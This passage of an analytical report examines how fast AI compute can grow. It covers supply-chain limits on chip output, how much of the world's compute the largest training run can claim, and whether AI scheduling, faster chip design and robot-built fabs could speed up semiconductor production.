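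Suppliers' caution also builds up along the chain. Patel says Nvidia plans for somewhat less compute than AI labs want, and suppliers further up plan for even less. A higher price may therefore not lead to more investment until suppliers believe it will last.

Events since March suggest they have begun to believe it. ASML now plans to produce by about 2028 what Patel expected it to produce in 2030, and TSMC has raised its spending. ASML has also agreed higher prices with its main customers, but it expects these to take effect partly in 2027 and fully from 2028, so they can't explain much of the increase so far.

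After reallocation ends, if computing power per wafer rises 40% a year, wafer output would have to grow 79% a year to keep compute growing 2.5 times a year. ASML's plans imply about 25% more scanners a year, plus the gains from faster models. Higher prices could plausibly raise wafer growth from 30% to 45% a year, which would raise compute growth from 1.8 to 2.0 times a year. A larger response would need new factories at several levels of the supply chain, which would have little effect before 2029 or 2030.

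### The largest training run can grow faster

Total compute limits how much AI the world can run, but developers of the most capable models may care more about the compute used in the largest training run, which produces a single model. That compute has grown faster than total compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training compute for the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, put the factor at 4.3 in December 2026. About half of the notable models in that database have no estimate of training compute, including many of the newest, so the recent trend is less certain.

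The largest estimate of training compute is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ a second at full speed. If the chips ran at 40% of that, the training took the equivalent of 270,000 H100s for 100 days. Broadcom alone shipped Google accelerators equivalent to 2 million H100s in one quarter of 2026. A lab with enough money could therefore train a much larger model without waiting for global chip production to grow.

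A training run can outgrow total compute only by taking a larger share of it. Let a be the run's share today and b the largest share it could reach. If training compute grows by a factor g each year and total compute by a factor h, the run can keep its faster growth for:

years = ln(b / a) / ln(g / h)

Suppose the largest training run uses 1% of the computing that the world's AI chips do in a year, and could use at most 20%. If the compute used by the largest run grows 4.3 times a year and total compute grows 2.5 times, the run reaches 20% in 5.5 years. If total compute grows only 1.8 times a year, it reaches 20% in 3.4 years. After that, the largest run can grow no faster than the total. The 1% and 20% are invented, but the result doesn't depend strongly on them. Starting from 2% would shorten the 3.4 years by about ten months.

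The leading labs are already taking a larger share of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. Most AI compute still belongs to other users, who run things like recommendation systems and image generators. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

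Labs can't devote all of this to training, because they also need chips to serve their customers. In March, Patel calculated that Anthropic would need another four gigawatts over the next ten months just to serve the customers it expected to gain. A lab that shifts those chips to training gives up the income that pays for them. The share a single training run can use may therefore stop rising long before the lab controls a large part of the world's compute.

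A large training run also needs many chips that can work together, usually at one site or a few connected ones. This requirement has not held training back so far. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has grown about 3.3 times a year since August 2024. That is faster than the growth in new chips but slower than the long-run growth in training compute. To keep training compute growing at its long-run rate, labs would have to train for longer, use their chips more efficiently or spread a run over several sites.

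## Whether AI and automation could speed up chip production

AI could increase the compute that chipmakers produce by helping engineers design chips that do more work per wafer, getting more good wafers and dies out of existing fabs, or speeding up the construction of new fabs and the tools inside them.

If the extra compute made AI more capable, AI could improve chip production further. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops of this kind.

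| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Delay in each turn of the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on AI itself | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to change the fabs, then many months to make the chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
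| Chip production | All labour for building and running fabs | Years to build a fab | 80% | 10⁵-fold |

Better designs and better-run fabs mostly belong to the chip technology loop, and faster construction belongs to chip production. The estimates in the last two columns are very rough. The chances assume that AI already does all the work in a loop and that regulation or conflict doesn't interfere. The room for improvement is the distance to physical limits, and today's kind of chip allows only about a 100-fold gain out of the total 10⁶-fold.

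Whether a loop accelerates depends on how much extra research achieves. Suppose AI does all chip research, and the amount it does each year rises in step with the power of its chips. If each doubling of total past research makes chips 2^r times as powerful, then:

time for the next doubling of research = time for the last one × 2^(1 − r)

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and if r is 0.5, it takes about 1.4 times as long. Davidson and colleagues estimate that r was about 5 for past hardware research, measured by computing power per dollar. But that research also used more laboratories and test equipment each year, which AI would not automatically supply, so they expect r to be lower for thinking alone, though probably still above 1.

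The formula leaves out the delays in the table. A new chip design can enter a fab within weeks, but AI gains little until fabs have made a lot of the chips. Davidson and colleagues estimated that it takes about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist. It now takes about seven months, based on how fast the world's AI compute is doubling.

### Better designs for the same wafers

Synopsys, which sells chip design software, reports that AI has made writing and checking a description of a circuit up to 50 times faster. Wang (2026) warns in *Between Spark and Silicon* that such figures do not measure how much sooner a company gets its chip. Engineers still have to lay out the circuit, verify it and test the finished product.

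Suppose a chip takes 30 months to develop: six to describe the circuit, 12 for layout and further checks, and 12 to make, test and correct the first chips. Describing the circuit 50 times faster would shorten the project to about 24 months, a saving of 20%. If layout and checks also became ten times faster, the project would take about 13 months, 12 of them spent on physical chips.

A 20% time saving would still make compute grow faster. If computing power per wafer doubled every 19 months instead of every 24, it would grow by about 54% a year instead of 41%. If wafer output also grew 30% a year, compute would grow 2.0-fold a year instead of 1.8-fold. This assumes that each chip generation would still double computing power per wafer despite the shorter gap.

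AI could also catch mistakes before manufacturing. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon, and 75% ran late. Fixing a serious mistake can require new masks and another production run.

### Learning to run a simulated fab

Much of the research on running existing fabs with AI uses a simulation called SMT2020. The version in *Learning to Optimize Capacity Planning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Andelfinger, Bi and colleagues, 2025) has 1,314 machines and ten products, each needing 242 to 583 steps. The simulation includes breakdowns, maintenance, setups and machines that process several lots at once.

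Andelfinger and colleagues trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many choices and learns to favour those that earn a reward. They increased the flow of wafers into the simulated fab by 25% to make its bottlenecks worse. Each week, the network could raise the uptime of five machines by 3% and cut the processing time of five by 10%. It could also add five permissions, each allowing a machine to run a particular step, and remove five others. Its reward was the improvement over an identical fab without these changes.

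| Result after 25 simulated weeks | Finished lots | Average cycle time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 6,020 | 59.1 days |
| Rule based on where wafers were waiting | 5,909 | 60.2 days |
| Random changes | 5,904 | 60.2 days |
| No changes | 5,873 | 60.5 days |

The network finished 1.9% more lots than the rule, 2.0% more than random changes and 2.5% more than no changes. The rule is a weak baseline, because it hardly beat random changes. The changes were also free, whereas a real fab would have to pay for faster machines and might not be able to get them. Training was unstable too. Results improved for the first 30 to 40 rounds and then fell back towards where they had started, and the 1.9% comes from round 40.

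Other researchers have used AI for dispatching, or choosing which lot a machine processes next. *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared a trained program with SMT2020's original dispatching rules over six simulated months. With the trained program, the paper's measure of cost was 17% lower in a version of the fab that makes large volumes of a few products, and cycle time was about 15.5% lower in a version with many products. A shorter cycle time speeds up deliveries but does not by itself mean more wafers.

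Gains shrink when the simulation is closer to a real fab. Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, tested the same methods on the public SMT2020 models and on a simulation built from a chipmaker's data. Output rose by a single-digit percentage on the public models but by at most 1% on the chipmaker's. Lateness on the chipmaker's model fell by up to 4%.

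The industrial fab had more than ten times as many products, and many steps could run on only some of the machines in a group. Specialists had already tuned its dispatching rules, so they were harder for the program to beat. Improvements over SMT2020's standard rules therefore probably overstate what a well-run fab could gain.

Dispatching is hard to learn because the effect of one choice on the whole fab may appear only after thousands more have been made. Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues developed a method for this problem with STMicroelectronics, described in *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026). They report consistent gains in output and utilisation, but these results also come from simulations of industrial conditions.

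### Gains in working fabs

McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* reports that AI on the factory floor typically raises equipment throughput by 3–5%. It lists uses such as checking machines after a breakdown, finding answers in maintenance manuals and reviewing proposed changes to the process. McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises chipmakers, does not name the fabs or explain how it measured the gain.

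McKinsey also reports that automatic checks cut downtime by 30%, or about 15 hours per failure. The etching machine from the earlier example loses eight hours a week to breakdowns and repairs. A 30% cut would save 2.4 hours and give the fab 1.7% more time on the machine. A total gain of 3–5% is therefore plausible if AI also reduces test wafers or speeds up maintenance.

Some fabs have made much larger gains at particular machines. McKinsey's *The power of digital* describes increases of up to 30% in the availability of bottleneck tools. Those fabs used data analysis to find their bottlenecks and then standardised how staff responded to breakdowns, so the gains didn't depend on advanced AI. A 30% increase is also possible only if availability starts low, for example if it rises from 70% to 91%.

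### When a 5% gain adds no wafers

In the hypothetical fab described earlier, the scanners limit output to 50,000 wafers a month, while the etching machines could handle 60,000. Making the scanners 5% faster adds 2,500 wafers a month, but making the etching machines 5% faster adds none. Faster etching might still shorten queues, and the owner could buy fewer etching machines for the next fab. The 3–5% gain that McKinsey reports for equipment therefore would not necessarily raise chip output by 3–5%.

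Bottlenecks can also move. If scanners limit output in 60% of weeks and etching machines in the other 40%, making the scanners 5% faster adds only about 3% over the year. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (Rahman, McCreadie and colleagues, 2026) tracked 22 lots through a Seagate fab in the summer of 2025. The worst delays moved from depositing insulating films to inspection within two months.

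Processing took only 20% of those lots' cycle time. Rahman and colleagues calculate that halving the wait at the worst step would shorten the average cycle time by 7.2%, and halving the waits at the worst five steps would shorten it by about 19%. Seagate has not tested this. The fab also uses older 200-millimetre wafers, so a leading-edge fab could gain more or less.

### What thinking can shorten

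Most delays in chipmaking are partly mental work and partly physical work.

| Task | What better thinking can shorten | What takes physical time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a yield problem | Finding the cause and choosing the next experiment | Making the test wafers |
| Approving a process change | Reviewing earlier changes and planning tests | Processing several lots and testing reliability |
| Designing a chip | Circuit design, layout and simulation | Making masks and the first wafers |
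| Building a fab | Planning and coordinating the work | Curing concrete, installing tools and testing them |
| Making an EUV scanner | Planning production and diagnosing faults | Making the mirrors, then assembling and aligning the parts |

Approving a process change normally takes nine to 12 months, and McKinsey says AI can cut this by up to 20%, or about two months. AI scheduling also shortened construction of one large North American fab by two months, or 10%.

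Some physical tasks take longer today than physics requires. For example, ASML plans to build its scanners faster partly by shortening its tests.

Accurate simulations could replace some test wafers, but fabs are difficult to simulate. In *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing*, Banad and Sharif (2026) point out that good data are scarce and change whenever a fab replaces a worn part or switches suppliers. An AI model trained on old data can therefore propose a recipe that looks right but ruins wafers. Banad and Sharif want developers to build physical laws into such models, which would reduce useless proposals. Even then, they say, the fab must test a recipe on real machines before using it in production.

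### Perfect scheduling and instant diagnosis

Imagine that from tomorrow every fab had perfect scheduling and could find the cause of any fault instantly, but still had today's machines.

The scanners in the invented fab are idle for 10% of their available time and out of order for another 10% of all hours. If perfect scheduling removed all the idle time, output would rise from 50,000 to about 55,600 wafers a month. If instant diagnosis also cut downtime by 30%, output would reach about 57,400, a total gain of 15%. The etching machines could just about keep up with that output. The 15% gain is an upper limit because, even with a perfect schedule, some breakdowns would leave other machines without work.

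Shorter queues would also give the fab a one-time increase in output. If cycle time fell from three months to two while the fab kept making 50,000 wafers a month, it would need 50,000 fewer unfinished wafers. These are half finished on average, so they contain as much work as 25,000 finished ones. The fab could deliver 25,000 extra wafers by starting fewer new ones for a while.

Better yield could add more than better scheduling. In the earlier example of a die with spare cores, halving the defect density gave 22% more usable AI dies. Combined with 15% more wafers, that would give 40% more usable dies. However, halving the defects of a mature process in one year would be difficult because engineers have already fixed the easiest problems.

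A new process would improve much faster. The next table shows how long it would take to reduce defects from 0.5 to 0.1 per square centimetre. The test wafers already skip most queues. Each round removes 30% of the remaining defects, except in the last row.

| Conditions | One round | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Today, with two weeks of analysis | 8 weeks | 8 months |
| Instant diagnosis | 6 weeks | 6 months |
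| Instant diagnosis and no queues | 4 weeks | 4 months |
| The same, removing 50% of defects per round | 4 weeks | 2 months |

AI helps most here by getting more information from each experiment, because the wafers still take about four weeks to process however fast the analysis is.

Within a year, the world might get up to 40% more AI dies from the same fabs, although the full gain would take months to arrive. A 40% increase equals about seven months of growth at 1.8 times a year. Memory and packaging plants would have to increase their output by a similar amount, or the extra dies would wait for parts.

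The number of EUV scanners and the amount of cleanroom space would hardly change in that year. ASML would have the same number of trained workers and the same stock of mirrors, and TSMC's unfinished fabs would still be under construction. Once the existing fabs had made these gains, growth would again depend mainly on new machines, though each new process would mature sooner.

### How much could robots change?

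An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States argues in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that physical delays would keep the gains from artificial general intelligence (AGI) small. The engineer takes AGI to mean AI that can do all office work at ten times human speed, and expects it to raise the growth rate of advanced chip capacity by only 20–30% over two to three years, from 14% a year to about 17–18%.

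That baseline is lower than the 30% a year that TSMC's plans suggest. The same relative improvement would raise the 30% to 36–39%, and annual compute growth from 1.8x to about 1.9x. The engineer describes the estimate as a guess based on experience.

The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little, because machines already do nearly everything in a leading-edge fab except maintenance and repairs. A robot that installed the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test robots for months before relying on them. More human technicians could help too, and some entry-level training takes only 8–10 weeks.

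Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers the whole economy and reaches a very different conclusion. If robots could do all physical work, they could build more robots, machine tools and factories, so a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth. Using American data on what 402 industries buy from each other, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years when construction delays are included.

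Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also estimate an initial doubling time of around a year. They expect a roughly tenfold gain from AI directing human workers, even before robots take over. This estimate partly assumes that average companies could become as productive as the best. Leading-edge fabs would probably gain far less from such catching up, because the gaps in uptime that BCG found between good and bad fabs were much smaller than threefold.

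The main reply to the engineer is that long lead times do not limit how many projects can run at once. Curing concrete takes about a month whether builders pour one foundation or a hundred. Suppose each unit of factory capacity makes enough equipment every year for k new units, which start work T years later. If capacity grows at a steady continuous rate g, then:

g = k × e^(−g × T)

With k = 1, each factory makes enough equipment in a year to copy itself.

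| Delay before new capacity works | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| 1 year | 15 months |
| 2 years | 20 months |
| 3 years | 24 months |

Even a three-year delay allows capacity to double every two years. Robots could also shorten the delay. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suggests that crews working day and night could finish factory buildings in three to six months, and notes that Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates that the whole economy could double every four to eight months if it changed its production methods to grow faster.

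Running experiments in parallel helps in a similar way, but an experiment that depends on another's result has to wait for it. If each experiment takes four weeks, five in sequence take 20 weeks, no matter how many other wafers the fab runs.

It is less clear whether robots could multiply the most specialised parts of the supply chain as easily as ordinary factories. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suggests that leading-edge chips could limit the growth of the whole economy. The author replies that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, and that building more plants at once can make up for long lead times. But an input that makes up a small share of cost can still be a bottleneck, as the packaging shortage of 2024 showed. A data set of 402 industries is also weak evidence about the few people at Zeiss who can make EUV mirrors.

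The two forecasts also cover different periods. The engineer considers the first two to three years after AGI arrives. Binder agrees that total production would take several years to double at first, because the economy has few autonomous robots and too few machine tools to build them. Robots could matter a lot in the long run without adding many AI chips in those first years.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that nobody has ever built chipmaking capacity at today's scale and speed, according to IO+'s *ASML sees AI influencing every stage*. The Samsung engineer would change their mind if AI helped ASML increase its output from about 65 EUV scanners a year to more than 200 within two years. The increases ASML is planning and studying would bring its output to about 110 in 2028.
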